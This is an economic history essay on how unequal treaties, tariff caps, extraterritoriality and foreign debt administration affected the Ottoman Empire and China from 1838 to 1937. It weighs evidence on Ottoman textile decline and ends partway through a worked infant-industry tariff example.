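# Economic development and living standards under semi-colonial subordination: the Ottoman Empire and China, 1838 to 1937

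## What did foreign powers control, and how can the economic effect be measured?

For much of the century after 1838, the Ottoman Empire and China were independent states that could not freely set their own customs duties. The Ottoman sultans ruled until 1922 and the Qing emperors until 1912, and republics succeeded both. But commercial treaties with Britain, France and other powers limited what these governments could charge on foreign goods and exempted foreign residents from the jurisdiction of local courts. As the two states' debts grew, foreigners also came to supervise some of their tax revenue. This was semi-colonial subordination, in which treaties or debts oblige a formally sovereign state to let foreign powers decide parts of its economic and legal policy. Historians usually call the agreements unequal treaties, because foreigners imposed them or obtained them under pressure and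 gained rights without granting equivalent rights in return.

### What the two governments still decided

Both governments kept the power to appoint ministers and governors, command armies, judge their own subjects and levy internal taxes. Ottoman revenue even grew. In *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective*, the economic historian Pamuk describes sharp fiscal gains in the nineteenth century, which may have helped the empire survive until the First World War.

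The Ottoman government could raise property and income taxes by itself, but it needed the foreign powers' consent to raise customs duties. 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Ottoman Empire)* (2017) describes an example of each. In 1912, during a war with Italy, the government passed a law raising property and income taxes by a quarter. In early 1914, close to bankruptcy, it sought a four per cent increase in customs duties. France and Russia agreed, with conditions, but Britain and Germany blocked the increase because they had tied their approval to a separate question, the Baghdad Railway.

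### The instruments of control

The Anglo-Ottoman commercial convention, signed at Balta Liman in August 1838, abolished local monopolies, let British merchants buy goods anywhere in the empire and fixed the duties on trade. According to *Ottoman De-Industrialization 1800-1913* (Pamuk and Williamson, 2009), the Ottoman government signed to win British support against Russia and Mohammed Ali, the ruler of Egypt. Several other European states obtained similar treaties within three years. The convention raised the import duty from 3 to 5 per cent, but the empire lost tariff autonomy, the power to set its own duties on imports and exports, and with it the option of protecting local industry later. The treaty that replaced the convention in 1861, printed in full in The Edinburgh Gazette, allowed import duties of up to 8 per cent.

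China signed its first such treaty, the Treaty of Nanjing, after losing the First Opium War. Britain had gone to war after a Chinese commissioner destroyed a large cargo of British-owned opium. The treaty, reproduced in USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*, opened Canton, Amoy, Foochow, Ningpo and Shanghai to British residence and trade, ceded Hong Kong, and abolished the monopoly of the Cohong, the licensed merchants through whom foreigners at Canton had to deal. Cities opened in this way became known as treaty ports. China also had to pay an indemnity (a payment by a defeated state to the victors) of 21 million dollars, mostly for Britain's war costs and partly for the destroyed opium. China had to pay much larger indemnities after later wars.

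The Treaty of Nanking set no tariff rate and promised only "a fair and regular Tariff". The trade regulations that followed forbade officials to charge anything beyond the agreed schedule (Foreign Office records, 1844). *China's Foreign Trade and Investment, 1800-1950* (Keller and Shiue, 2020) puts the intended rate at about 5 per cent of a good's value, but the effective rate often at 3 per cent or less, because prices rose while the duties stayed fixed.

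Later treaties widened these terms. The United States and France signed their own treaties in 1844. The Treaty of Tianjin (1858) opened more ports, admitted foreign ships to the Yangtze and in principle let foreign goods travel inland without further duty once they had been taxed on entry. Most-favoured-nation clauses entitled each treaty power to whatever China granted any other. They also made the system hard to undo, because a Chinese government that wanted a higher tariff had to persuade all the powers.

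Extraterritoriality exempts foreigners from local courts and lets their own consuls judge them. In the Ottoman Empire it rested on the capitulations, privileges that sultans had granted to European traders for centuries. Kasaba (1992) points out in *Open-Door Treaties* that the earlier Ottoman and Chinese grants were unilateral, whereas the 1838 and 1842 documents were bilateral agreements. A ruler can withdraw a grant alone but needs the other party's consent to change a treaty.

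The legal exemption could shield foreigners even from punishment for serious crimes, as a case in Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* shows. In July 1905 a bomb meant for the sultan killed twenty-six people. Charles Edouard Joris, a Belgian, confessed to preparing and placing it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium, though not a great power, rejected the judgment on the ground that only its consular courts could try Belgians, and the Ottoman government released him. Most consular court cases were more ordinary, and some involved local people. *The Economic Consequences of the Opium War* (Keller and Shiue 2021) reports that many Chinese landowners leased property to foreigners on paper so that a foreign court would hear any dispute about it.

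Foreigners were also involved in collecting revenue in both countries, for the Qing court in China and for creditors in the Ottoman Empire. Foreign consuls at Shanghai founded the Chinese Maritime Customs Service in 1854, when the Taiping Rebellion had left officials unable to collect the duties. Foreigners managed the service, though it nominally came under China's foreign office, and it passed the revenue to the court after deducting its costs. Keller and Shiue find that the court received more this way than it had from its own collectors. The Ottoman Empire accepted the Ottoman Public Debt Administration in 1881, after defaulting on its foreign debts. The administration collected certain Ottoman taxes to pay bondholders, and Okur (2024) likens it to a second ministry of finance. By June 1914, about 14 million of an expected 28 million liras of state revenue were due to go to it, according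 to 1914-1918-online.

### A short chronology

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1838 | Britain and the Ottoman Empire sign the convention of Balta Liman, in force from March 1839 |
| 1842 | The Treaty of Nanjing ends the First Opium War |
| 1844 | The United States and France conclude similar treaties with China |
| 1854 | Foreign consuls found the customs service at Shanghai |
| 1858 | The Treaty of Tianjin extends the treaty-port system during the Second Opium War (1856–1860) |
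| 1861 | A new Anglo-Ottoman treaty caps import duties at 8 per cent |
| 1881 | The Ottoman Public Debt Administration begins work |
| 1895 | China, defeated by Japan, accepts a large indemnity and admits foreign factories to the treaty ports |
| 1901 | China accepts a further indemnity after the Boxer uprising |
| 1914 | The Ottoman government suspends debt payments and declares the capitulations void |
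| 1923 | The Treaty of Lausanne ends extraterritoriality in Turkey and the legal powers of the debt administration |
| 1928–1930 | The powers recognize China's tariff autonomy; a Chinese national tariff takes effect in February 1929 |
| 1929 | Turkey introduces a tariff of its own |

The recovery came piecemeal. Turkey shed the foreign courts in 1923 but not the foreign tariff: the commercial convention signed at Lausanne, in the copy kept by the Turkish Embassy in Rome, still fixed Turkish duties by formula, with multipliers that dated from March of that year. A new agreement with Britain, 

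published as the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* (1930), followed in March 1930. China regained its tariff first and its courts later. Foreign jurisdiction there lasted until 1943.

### What to measure

GDP per head, the value of a country's yearly output divided by its population, is the broadest measure historians use. They express it in inflation-adjusted international dollars to compare countries. Nineteenth-century figures are reconstructed from scattered records of harvests, prices and trade, and have wide margins of error. GDP also counts everything produced in a territory, regardless of who receives the proceeds, so it includes all the profits of a foreign-owned mill. If a government sends a tenth of national output abroad as an indemnity, GDP need not change, though residents have a tenth less to spend.

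GDP also does not show who gains. Pamuk and Williamson explain why with a simplified model of a country that exports farm goods and imports manufactures. When trade barriers fall, exports fetch more at home and imports cost less, so the terms of trade (the price of exports divided by the price of imports) improve. Labour moves from workshops to fields, and the country deindustrializes, meaning that manufacturing employment falls in absolute numbers or as a share of all work. GDP nevertheless rises in the short run. Whether labourers are better off depends on what the country exports. If it exports wheat, bread becomes more expensive, which may cancel out their saving on cloth. Food prices matter much less if the export is silk or opium. Over a longer period the country may grow more slowly, if industry generates improvements in productivity that farming does not.

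Real wages, which measure what pay can buy, are a closer guide to ordinary living standards. One version, the welfare ratio, divides a worker's yearly earnings by the cost of keeping a family at bare subsistence. But the surviving pay records mostly cover men in towns, while most Ottoman and Chinese families worked the land. Daily rates also leave out how many days of work a man could find and what his wife earned by spinning before factory yarn arrived, so a household could lose income even if his wage stayed the same.

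Average adult height reflects food and illness during the years of growth, so it can cover people who never earned a wage. It reflects these conditions only after a delay, since conscripts measured in 1900 grew up in the 1880s and 1890s. Armies and prisons did not measure a representative sample of the population. A fall in average height may also reflect either less food or more disease. Cheaper clothing or lamp oil would hardly affect height.

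The last measure is home producers' share of a market, such as local weavers' share of all the cotton cloth sold in a country. It is useful for tracking competition but a poor guide to jobs or welfare, because it can fall while output grows. If local weavers sell 80 of 100 bolts, and a generation later 100 of 200, their share drops from 80 to 50 per cent even though their output has grown by a quarter and customers have twice as much cloth.

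Gaps in the records can distort comparisons over time. China's trade statistics are good largely because foreigners ran the customs service, but it counted goods on steamers and other foreign-type ships and left most native junks to Chinese officials. Keller and Shiue estimate that the service covered 80 to 90 per cent of foreign trade in the 1860s and practically all of it by 1904. Better coverage alone would therefore make trade appear to grow by about 11 to 25 per cent. Ottoman evidence is thinner, and Pamuk and Williamson complain that accounts of industrial decline usually rest on anecdotes and patchy series. The empire also lost territory throughout the period, so totals for 1830 and 1910 cover different populations unless historians use constant borders.

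### Better off than what?

Even a perfect measure needs a comparison. "Better off" can mean better than before, better than others, or better than the same people would have been without the constraint (the counterfactual). Only comparison with the counterfactual gives the effect of semi-colonial subordination. The invented figures below, for income per head, show how much the answers can differ.

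| | 1840 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| The country under the treaties | 100 | 130 |
| Its rivals | 100 | 200 |
| The country without the treaties, if they did harm | 100 | 160 |
| The country without the treaties, if they helped | 100 | 115 |

The country is 30 per cent richer than before, but it has slipped from equality with its rivals to 65 per cent of their income. If its income would have reached 160 without the treaties, they lowered it by nearly a fifth; if it would have reached only 115, they raised it by 13 per cent. The first two rows, which compare the country with its past and with its rivals, are the same in both cases, so measuring them better would not show which case is true. Neither growth in a treaty port nor a widening gap with Britain is therefore enough to show whether the treaties helped or did harm.

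Researchers cannot observe how these economies would have developed without foreign control, so they look for substitutes. Keller and Shiue compare Chinese regions that had treaty ports, customs stations or consulates with regions that had none. Foreigners may have picked places that would have prospered anyway, so the study adjusts for how likely each region was to attract a foreign presence, given its earlier characteristics, and checks whether the chosen regions were already developing faster. It finds no sign that they were. It finds that the foreign presence brought gains in industry and credit but damaged the state's capacity to enforce its rules.

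Even with careful adjustment, comparing regions in this way can estimate only the effect of a nearby foreign presence, not the total effect of the treaty system on China. The tariff cap applied to the whole country and the central treasury bore the indemnities, and any harm that two regions suffered equally does not appear in the difference between them.

Pamuk and Williamson instead use a three-sector model of the economy to estimate how much of Ottoman industrial decline came from cheaper transport, rising productivity in European factories, Ottoman wage costs and Ottoman policy. They also compare the empire with other poor regions that faced the same imports. This approach can estimate national effects, but the results depend on the model's assumptions and the choice of comparison countries. Japan, the usual example of an Asian state that stayed in control, is a difficult comparison because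 it had Western courts from 1856 to 1899, according to Kayaoglu.

A study must also specify which constraint its counterfactual removes. It might let the Ottoman Empire set its own tariffs, with everything else unchanged, or it might remove the whole settlement and consider what would have followed a refusal to sign. The Ottoman government signed in 1838 to gain an ally, and a refusal might have left it facing Russia and Mohammed Ali without British support. When China signed in August 1842, British forces were on the Yangtze, and the alternative was more war. The treaties could therefore have been harmful compared with removing the tariff cap alone, and still preferable to refusing.

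## Did the free-trade treaties destroy Ottoman industry?

Textiles are the obvious place to look for damage from the treaties, because they employed by far the largest share of Ottoman industrial workers and were Britain's main export. The empire made practically all its own cotton cloth until about 1820 but imported most of it by the 1870s. The convention of Balta Liman was signed midway through this period, and historians have often treated it as a major cause of the change.

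### The traditional account

The economic historian Charles Issawi gave the best-known version of this account. He wrote that the Napoleonic Wars sheltered Middle Eastern producers for a time. After the wars, factories produced large quantities of cheap goods, safer seas and better ships cut the cost of shipping them, and the commercial treaties "froze import duties at low levels" (quoted in Pamuk and Williamson).

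In his longer treatment, *The Economic History of the Middle East 1800–1914*, Issawi (1966) blames the treaties less than this suggests. He dates the start of the decline in Middle Eastern crafts to the twelfth or thirteenth century and describes the region as a heavy importer of European manufactures by the sixteenth. Its exports of cotton yarn suffered first from a French protective duty of 1761 and then from English spinning machines. On this view, the convention helped foreign competitors who were already outcompeting the region's producers.

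The convention was a rather odd free-trade treaty, since it raised duties on both imports and exports. The articles that Issawi reprints set a duty of 9 per cent on goods bought for export when they reached the port, in place of all other internal duties, and another 3 per cent when they left it. The total was 12 per cent, compared with an earlier export duty of 3 per cent.

The convention's less visible provisions may have mattered more. Pamuk and Williamson point out that foreign merchants no longer had to pay an 8 per cent customs duty on goods moving within the empire, while Ottoman merchants still did. A local trader who sent Aleppo cloth to another province therefore paid 8 per cent, while a British importer sending Manchester cloth to the same place paid 5 per cent at the port and no internal duty. They say this must have put local industry at a serious disadvantage, but they know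 of no study that measures it. The convention was only partly responsible, because the internal duty was the Ottoman government's own and the government remained free to abolish it for everyone.

British goods were arriving in quantity well before 1838. Issawi quotes figures from Urquhart, a British writer on Turkey, who put British exports there at about £532,000 in 1827 and £1,140,000 in 1830, nine-tenths of it cotton. They doubled again before 1837. Pamuk (1984), in *The Ottoman Empire in the "Great Depression" of 1873-1896*, finds that after the treaties the volume of Ottoman imports grew by 6.4 per cent a year between about 1840 and 1853. Trade with Europe had grown by less than 1.5 per cent a year between 1780 and 1830, but he thinks the acceleration probably began soon after the Napoleonic Wars. In that article he still gave the treaties an important role in turning the economy towards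 the world market. In a book three years later, he argued that historians had overstated that role, because the government had already taken a liberal course in 1826, when the sultan abolished the Janissaries. This military corps included many urban guildsmen and had been the strongest advocate of protection.

### Looms, yarn and market shares

Much of the evidence for a collapse comes from travellers and consuls. Issawi reprints a chapter by the French writer Ubicini, who reported 2,000 muslin looms at Scutari and Tirnova in 1812 and only 200 in 1841. Bursa and Diyarbakir, once famous for velvets and satins, made less than a tenth of what they had made thirty or forty years earlier. The two special causes Ubicini named were the craftsmen's attachment to old methods and the sultan's dress reforms, which created demand for European cloth that Ottoman workshops could not make as cheaply. He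 did not name the convention as a special cause.

The most quoted figures are the loom counts for Aleppo and Damascus, the two great Syrian weaving cities. Aleppo had an estimated 40,000 handlooms in the eighteenth century, 25,000 in the 1820s and an average of 5,125 between 1838 and 1850. Damascus went from 34,000 to 12,000 to 2,355 over the same periods. Pamuk and Williamson calculate that both cities lost about 80 per cent of their looms between the 1820s and the 1840s. But Damascus had already lost 22,000 looms by the 1820s, more than two-thirds of its total decline, and Aleppo had lost 15,000. A treaty signed in 1838 cannot explain those earlier losses. Some may even predate British factories, since British merchants were already taking over Atlantic and European markets in the late eighteenth century.

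Any single count of looms may be unreliable. Issawi (1980), in *De-industrialization and Re-industrialization in the Middle East since 1800*, collects several that cannot all be right. British consular reports gave Aleppo about 5,500 looms in 1856 and 10,000 in 1859, so either the number nearly doubled in three years or the consuls were counting different things. A Russian consul reported 50,000 looms in all the Syrian cities in 1840, when, according to the other figures, Aleppo and Damascus together had fewer than 8,000.

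Cotton yarn gives a steadier series. Pamuk reconstructed it for the area within the borders of 1911 (Macedonia, present-day Turkey, greater Syria and Iraq), calculating home production as consumption minus imports plus exports. Imports and exports come from trade records, but consumption is an estimate, and any error in it makes the production figure wrong by the same amount. By this calculation, domestic spinning fell from 11,550 tons a year in 1820–22 to 8,250 in 1840–42 and 3,000 in 1870–72.

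The fall was 29 per cent over the first twenty years and 64 per cent over the next thirty, or 74 per cent overall. (The working paper gives the 74 per cent for the second period alone.) The yearly rate of decline doubled after 1840, from about 1.7 to about 3.4 per cent. The treaties could explain this, but so could the falling price of British cloth. The Ottoman terms of trade improved most steeply in the same years, so timing alone cannot separate the two effects.

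Pamuk and Williamson set the Ottoman record beside three others. The figures are percentages of the home textile market that domestic producers supplied.

| | Early nineteenth century | 1870s | 1910s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | 97 (1820s) | 25–35 | 20–26 |
| India | 95 (1833) | 35–42 (1877) | – |
| Indonesia | 82 (1822) | 38 (1870) | 11 (1913) |
| Mexico | 75 (1800s) | 60 (1879) | – |

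In 1800 India still produced 6 or 7 per cent more cloth than it used. The abstract of *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule*, an earlier and similar study, reports a longer decline, with India's share of world industrial output falling from about 25 per cent in 1750 to 2 per cent in 1900. Part of that fall reflects the growth of European and American output, so the shares in the table are safer to compare.

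By the 1870s the Ottoman Empire, which had its own sultan but was bound by trade treaties, had lost as much of its home market as British India or the Dutch East Indies. Mexico, which was independent and set its own tariffs, kept more of its market. Average duties in Latin America were about 30 per cent in the middle of the period from 1865 to 1905, four times the Ottoman level. The difference cannot be credited to tariffs alone, because Mexico also differed in what it exported and in how its food prices moved, and both had large effects on the outcome in Pamuk and Williamson's model.

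### Why labour left the workshops

Employment figures for the period are scarce, so Pamuk and Williamson work from prices. In their model, workers can move between making textiles, growing crops for export (wheat, fruit, olive oil, opium, silk, tobacco and wool), and growing crops for domestic use (barley, rye, lentils and beans). World markets set the prices of textiles and export crops, because the empire trades too little to affect them, while local supply and demand set the prices of domestic crops.

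The assumption that wages follow the price of food comes from W. Arthur Lewis, an economist who studied economies where most people live close to subsistence. If the price of barley doubles, employers have to pay labourers twice as much for them to eat as before.

A workshop owner profits from keeping a weaver only while the cloth from a day's work sells for at least a day's wage. The decision therefore depends on the wage divided by the price of cloth, or how much cloth it takes to pay for a day of labour. Economists call this the own wage in textiles. It can rise because cheaper imports push down the price of local cloth, or because dearer food pushes up money wages. Either way, some textile work becomes unprofitable and labour leaves the industry.

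Foreign trade affects both parts of the ratio. Steamships and English mills make cloth cheaper in Izmir, and foreign buyers bid up the price of wheat and figs. Export crops may also displace barley from good land. Export farms can more easily pay the higher wage because their crops sell for more.

Pamuk and Williamson's price series fit this account well between 1800 and 1860. The price of imported textiles fell by nearly three-quarters over those years, while money wages rose by 85 per cent. Measured in cloth, a day's labour therefore cost about seven times as much in 1860 as in 1800. About two-thirds of the yearly increase came from cheaper cloth and one-third from higher wages. Measured in export crops, the cost of a day's labour rose by only about 60 per cent. Consumer prices doubled, so the real wage fell by 8 per cent, which is roughly consistent with Lewis's assumption of a constant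 real wage.

The same mechanism can explain the decline of Indian weaving, although the price of India's exports relative to its imports rose far less, by under half a per cent a year in the first half of the century. If the external price shock had been the only cause, Indian weavers should have suffered little. Williamson's work on India attributes much of the decline to poor harvests and dearer grain, which raised wages.

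The evidence calls for caution because the wages are those of unskilled building workers in Istanbul, not village spinners, and because the model fails after 1880. Between then and 1913, the cost of labour measured in cloth rose by about another 80 per cent. That should have driven more weavers out of business, but the volume of weaving doubled. Pamuk and Williamson accept that the model loses its relevance in this period, because real wages were rising, and they suppose that productivity had improved.

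### How much came from the treaties?

The summary measure in their study is the terms of trade. On an index with 1860 at 100, the Ottoman terms of trade were 39 in 1800, so a given quantity of exports bought about 2.6 times as many imports in 1860 as in 1800, an increase of 156 per cent. (The working paper also calls this a "260 percent increase", which confuses the multiple with the gain.) Most of the rise came after the late 1830s, when the terms of trade more than doubled in two decades.

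To isolate the effect of policy, Pamuk and Williamson list the duties, internal taxes and transport costs for each period and calculate how much each change alone would have altered the price of exports relative to imports inside the empire. A positive figure means more pressure on local textiles.

| Change | Effect at the ports (%) | Effect inland (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties of 1838–41 | +2 | +6 |
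| New duties of the 1860s | −14 | +8 |
| Railways and the end of the internal tax, from 1870 | 0 | +30 |
| Higher import duty of 1907 | −3 | −3 |

The 2 and 6 per cent that they attribute to the treaties are very small compared with a world-price movement of 156 per cent, or even with the doubling after the late 1830s. This is the strongest evidence against the traditional account.

The column for the ports contains a sign error. A higher export duty reduces what a grower receives, on the coast as well as inland. Pamuk and Williamson remark that such duties give some relief to industries that compete with imports, but their calculation counts the higher export duty of 1838 as a gain for coastal exporters and its later reduction as a loss. With the sign corrected, the treaties lowered the relative price of exports at the ports by about 2 per cent, and the new duties of the 1860s raised it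 by about 8 per cent, as they did inland.

The correction hardly matters for 1838, because the effect is tiny in either direction. It matters more for the 1860s, when the import duty rose to 8 per cent and the export duty fell to 8 per cent, then by one point a year until it reached 1 per cent (Panza 2023, *Trade and Development in the Middle East, 1500-1914*). Pamuk and Williamson argue that these changes, together with a 17 per cent fall in the world terms of trade, reduced the ratio on the coast by 31 per cent and greatly eased the pressure on workshops there. The corrected reduction is only about 9 per cent.

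The inland figure may be too low because the calculation keeps the 8 per cent internal tax on exports until 1870, on top of the 12 per cent duty. Article 4 of the convention let British merchants bring export goods to the port free of every internal charge except the 9 per cent that was already part of the 12 per cent duty. If these buyers stopped paying the internal tax in 1838, the treaties raised the relative price of exports inland by about 14 per cent. That is more than double the published estimate but less than a tenth of the change in world prices.

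Pamuk and Williamson's calculation of the treaties' effect includes only duties, taxes and transport, so it has a bigger omission, the abolition of the monopolies. Before 1838 the government could restrict who bought a crop and at what price, and where officials held the price down, growers had less reason to plant more. Pamuk and Williamson say that abolishing the monopolies had a powerful short-run effect on deindustrialization, but their figures give no way to estimate how much it would add to the treaties' effect.

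The world-price data also have weaknesses. No series of Ottoman import prices exists for the years before 1854, so British export prices stand in for them. The export index averages six goods, with tobacco and raisins priced in Philadelphia, silk and wool in Britain and opium in Calcutta, adjusted for freight and insurance where the sources allow. A grower near Ankara would not have received these prices. Still, the price of British cotton goods fell enormously by any measure, and the treaties did not cause the fall. If the Ottoman Empire had kept its old 3 per cent import duty, it would have faced the same surge of imported cloth, at slightly lower prices at the port.

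The treaty duties did not destroy Ottoman textiles, because they were small and some of them helped the industry. The abolition of monopolies may have sped up the shift to export crops, and the unequal internal tax surely took some business from Ottoman merchants, but neither had nearly as large an effect as the sevenfold rise in the cost of labour measured in cloth.

### Was there a collapse at all?

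Donald Quataert, a historian of Ottoman labour and manufacturing, disputed the other half of the traditional account. He thought that Pamuk had undercounted hand-spun yarn, and in a 1993 book he estimated that hand-spinning still supplied at least a quarter of the cotton yarn used in the empire around 1900. He also objected that the reconstruction left out the work that imports created, since imported yarn needed weaving and imported plain cloth needed dyeing and printing.

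A British consular report from Syria in the 1830s similarly called cotton yarn "a two-edged sword", because it was a British product that also supplied Syrian manufacturers with their material. Issawi concludes that yarn imports destroyed local spinning but allowed hand-weaving to survive for another hundred years.

Pamuk and Williamson accept an upward revision of the spinning figures but still see an overall decline, since Quataert never offered a revised total. They seem right, because even if spinners made 6,000 tons of yarn in 1870–72, twice Pamuk's estimate of 3,000, output would have fallen by almost half in fifty years.

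Their reply about the weavers is less convincing. They doubt that cheap yarn can explain why the weavers survived, because weavers abroad could buy it just as cheaply. Imported yarn did not put an Aleppo weaver ahead of a Lancashire mill, but it let him catch up on yarn costs, since he had previously worked with expensive hand-spun yarn and the mill had not. He could then compete through his lower pay and his knowledge of what his customers liked to wear. British firms tried to imitate Ottoman styles and often failed.

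Quataert goes further in *The introduction of modern technology in Ottoman industry*, arguing that historians have looked for industry in the wrong places. The empire had at most several hundred factories with powered machinery. They employed a few tens of thousands of people, and their engines produced about 2 per cent of the horsepower of factories in Austria-Hungary. Most manufacturing went on in homes and small workshops, largely by women, where tax collectors and visiting consuls were unlikely to notice it. These producers adopted machine-made yarn, synthetic dyes and the sewing machine, which were cheap and simple and saved labour where it was scarce. Some trades collapsed, but Quataert says many survived and changed their methods and markets.

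He argues persuasively that the older evidence is weak, since a consul who counted idle looms in the bazaar would miss the working ones in the villages. But the records also omit women who stopped spinning because factory yarn had become so cheap, and there must have been a great many of them. Many of the trades that survived did so by paying skilled people very little.

Before the treaties, the state had built a few large factories around Istanbul, and Mohammed Ali had done the same in Egypt, with monopolies to protect them. Fuel and skilled labour were short, and many of the managers were soldiers. Ubicini describes a government foundry near the capital whose iron cost more than fifty piastres a quintal when the market price was forty-two. The treaties removed the monopolies and ensured that such factories would not last long. The historian Roger Owen believed that they would have closed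 even without free trade, and Pamuk and Williamson report his view without disputing it.

### Recovery after 1880, and the railways

Both sides agree that the decline slowed or stopped in the last decades of the nineteenth century. The number of handlooms in Aleppo and Damascus shows no trend between 1860 and the First World War, and the volume of weaving doubled from 1880 to the war. Town weavers used imported yarn to make cotton and mixed cloths, and merchants sent much of this cloth to distant customers in Anatolia, Syria and even Egypt. Hand-spinning kept shrinking, and the trend in rural weaving is much less clear.

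Domestic producers' share of the market still slipped because total cloth sales grew faster than domestic output. If domestic output doubled, total sales grew to roughly two and a half times their earlier size.

Pamuk and Williamson link the recovery to prices, arguing that the pressure on workshops eased once the terms of trade stopped improving. Pamuk's index for trade with the industrial countries (1880 = 100) fell from about 106 in the early 1870s to 87 in the late 1880s, then returned to 106 by 1911–13. Prices can therefore explain some relief in the 1880s, but weaving kept growing after 1896, when the terms of trade were improving again and so working against it. Quataert's explanation, cheap yarn and better methods, fits those years better.

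The revival varied by region. Panza (2013), in *De-industrialization and re-industrialization in the Middle East*, studies the decline and revival of textile manufacturing in Egypt and the Izmir region between 1850 and 1914. In a later survey, she presents cotton textiles in western Anatolia as the main Ottoman case of a reversal. Issawi is more pessimistic about the crafts, which in his account declined until well after the First World War, though he dates the beginnings of modern factory industry to around the 1890s.

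Some trades never collapsed. Foreign customers wanted Ottoman carpets, lace, embroidery, copperware and inlaid wood, and these industries grew with the export trade. Carpet-making stayed in villages and small towns, while silk-reeling, the unwinding of cocoons into thread, moved into steam-powered factories. In the 1840s, Bursa wove only 400,000 piastres' worth of silk cloth a year but exported nearly nine million piastres' worth of raw silk and dried cocoons. Ubicini offered these figures as proof of decay, but they show that the town's growers and reelers had found a much larger trade than the one its weavers had lost.

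Away from the coast, the cost of transport had protected local producers more than tariffs had. Most Ottoman rivers were not navigable all year, so goods went overland, often by camel. *Market Integration in the Ottoman Empire and Eastern Mediterranean* (Ceylan, Karaman and Pamuk, 2025) cites estimates that the price of wheat almost doubled over a hundred kilometres by road. Cloth is worth far more for its weight than wheat, so it travelled further, but transport still added to its price.

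Railways removed part of this protection. Pamuk and Williamson assume that railways lowered textile prices in the interior by about 7 per cent and raised the prices of farm exports by about 15 per cent. On these assumptions, the railways and the end of the 8 per cent internal tax together improved the interior's terms of trade by 30 per cent, five times the effect they find for the treaties there. They conclude that deindustrialization continued inland after 1870, though it had subsided on the coast.

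That date is too early for much of the interior. The Anatolian Railway reached the wheat provinces of Ankara and Konya only in the early 1890s, during a burst of construction that Pamuk attributes to rivalry between German and French capital. Until then, those provinces could not send wheat to Istanbul or Izmir. Ceylan and colleagues, who compiled 2,548 yearly wheat prices from 26 Ottoman cities, find that railways integrated markets late and unevenly because the companies that built them gave priority to foreign trade. In 1914 the parts of the interior without a railway were still cut off from international markets, so weavers there remained protected from imports and their neighbours still paid more for cloth.

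The loom counts also do not support a second collapse inland. The number of looms in Aleppo and Damascus, both inland cities, held steady through the decades when the model predicts continued pressure on the interior. The 30 per cent figure is calculated from transport costs and taxes, not from a count of lost jobs. Railways may also have helped some town weavers by carrying their cloth to more distant customers.

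### The option that the treaties removed

Pamuk and Williamson measure the immediate effect of the treaties by comparing the duties of 1837 with those of 1841. They mention that the treaties also prevented the Ottomans from raising tariffs later to protect industry, but their comparison cannot measure the effect of that restriction. Average Ottoman tariffs stayed at about 7.5 per cent between 1865 and 1905.

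A duty of 30 per cent instead of 8 would have made imported cloth about a fifth dearer at the port. Judging by their price series, this could not have offset the fall of nearly three-quarters in cloth prices between 1800 and 1860, but it would have cancelled almost two-thirds of the further 24 per cent fall in imported textile prices over the next twenty years. The tariff that the empire could not impose was thus far larger than the few per cent it exchanged in 1838. Customers would have paid for it in dearer cloth, and a model of labour moving between three sectors cannot show whether it would have produced modern mills, the usual reason for protecting new industries.

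It is also uncertain that the government would have used the power to raise tariffs. Quataert traces low import duties partly to European pressure and partly to a much older Ottoman concern with keeping the population supplied, which led officials to welcome imports and distrust exports. The government also taxed goods moving between its own provinces because it needed the money. A sultan with full control of tariffs in 1860 might well have kept them low. But he could have raised them later, after workshops had closed and opinion had changed, whereas under the treaties he first had to seek the consent of the countries selling the cloth.

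## Did losing control of tariffs hold back industry?

In April 1907 the Ottoman government persuaded six European powers to let it raise its import duty from 8 to 11 per cent. The *Protocol between the United Kingdom, Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, and Turkey* (UK Treaty Series, 1909) limited the increase to seven years and attached conditions. The government had to spend its share of the extra money in three Macedonian provinces, accept whatever changes a Financial Commission made to those provinces' budget, supply the gendarmes that the general reorganizing the force asked for, and put 100,000 liras into customs buildings. It also promised not to impose stamp duties or other new taxes on customs operations. If it failed to meet any of these conditions, the powers could reconsider their agreement. The government still had to ask the other treaty states for their assent.

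### The capped rates

The traditional Ottoman duty on foreign trade under Islamic law was 10 per cent, according to Birdal's *Ottoman Borrowing in the Pre-OPDA Period*, part of a history of the empire's public debt. Grants to European traders brought the rate below 5 per cent from the sixteenth century, and in 1673 France became the first to receive a grant fixing it at 3 per cent.

| Year | Ottoman Empire and Turkey | China |
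|---|---|---|
| 1673 | 3% | – |
| 1838 | 5% | – |
| 1842–43 | – | Fixed sums, meant to equal about 5% |
| 1858 | – | Fixed sums revised, again to about 5% |
| 1861 | 8% | – |
| 1902 | – | Fixed sums revised, again to about 5% |
| 1907 | 11% | – |
| 1914 | 15% | – |
| 1916 | Fixed sums that differ by product | – |
| 1929 | Own tariff | Own tariff |

The 1838 increase in import duty may not have raised the total tax on imports. Birdal mentions that buyers of foreign goods had been paying a supplementary 2 per cent on top of the 3 per cent duty. If they still paid it in 1837, and the new duty replaced it, the total stayed the same. The rise to 15 per cent, which Britain and Germany had blocked early in 1914, went through before the end of that year.

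The average Ottoman tariff of about 7.5 per cent was typical of Asia. The United States and Latin America charged about 30 per cent, and Pamuk and Williamson add that both charged even more on manufactures. A uniform 8 per cent tariff also gave local workshops hardly any advantage, because it taxed foreign cloth at the same rate as the imported yarn and dyes they used to make their own.

China's duties were fixed sums of silver, so their real burden fell when prices rose and grew when prices fell. By 1858 several goods had become cheaper and British merchants were paying well over 5 per cent, so the Treaty of Tianjin provided for a revision. After the early 1870s silver lost value against gold, prices in silver rose, and the real burden of the duties shrank. China did not get a general revision in its own favour until 1902.

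### One mill under two duties

The usual case for a high tariff in a poor country is the infant-industry argument. A new industry that loses to foreign rivals at first may be able to beat them once its workers and managers have learned the trade, and a temporary tariff keeps it in business until then. Alexander Hamilton made this argument for American cotton mills and Friedrich List for German ones.

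Suppose, for simplicity, that customers buy 1,000 bolts of cloth a year whatever the price. Imported cloth arrives at a price of 100 a bolt, and a local mill needs 125 to cover its costs.

| | Duty of 5% | Duty of 30%, mill makes 400 bolts | Duty of 30%, mill makes all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a bolt | 105 | 130 | just under 130 |
| Customers pay | 105,000 | 130,000 | almost 130,000 |
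| Treasury collects | 5,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| Mill's profit | none; it closes | 2,000 | almost 5,000 |
| Extra cost of weaving at home | 0 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

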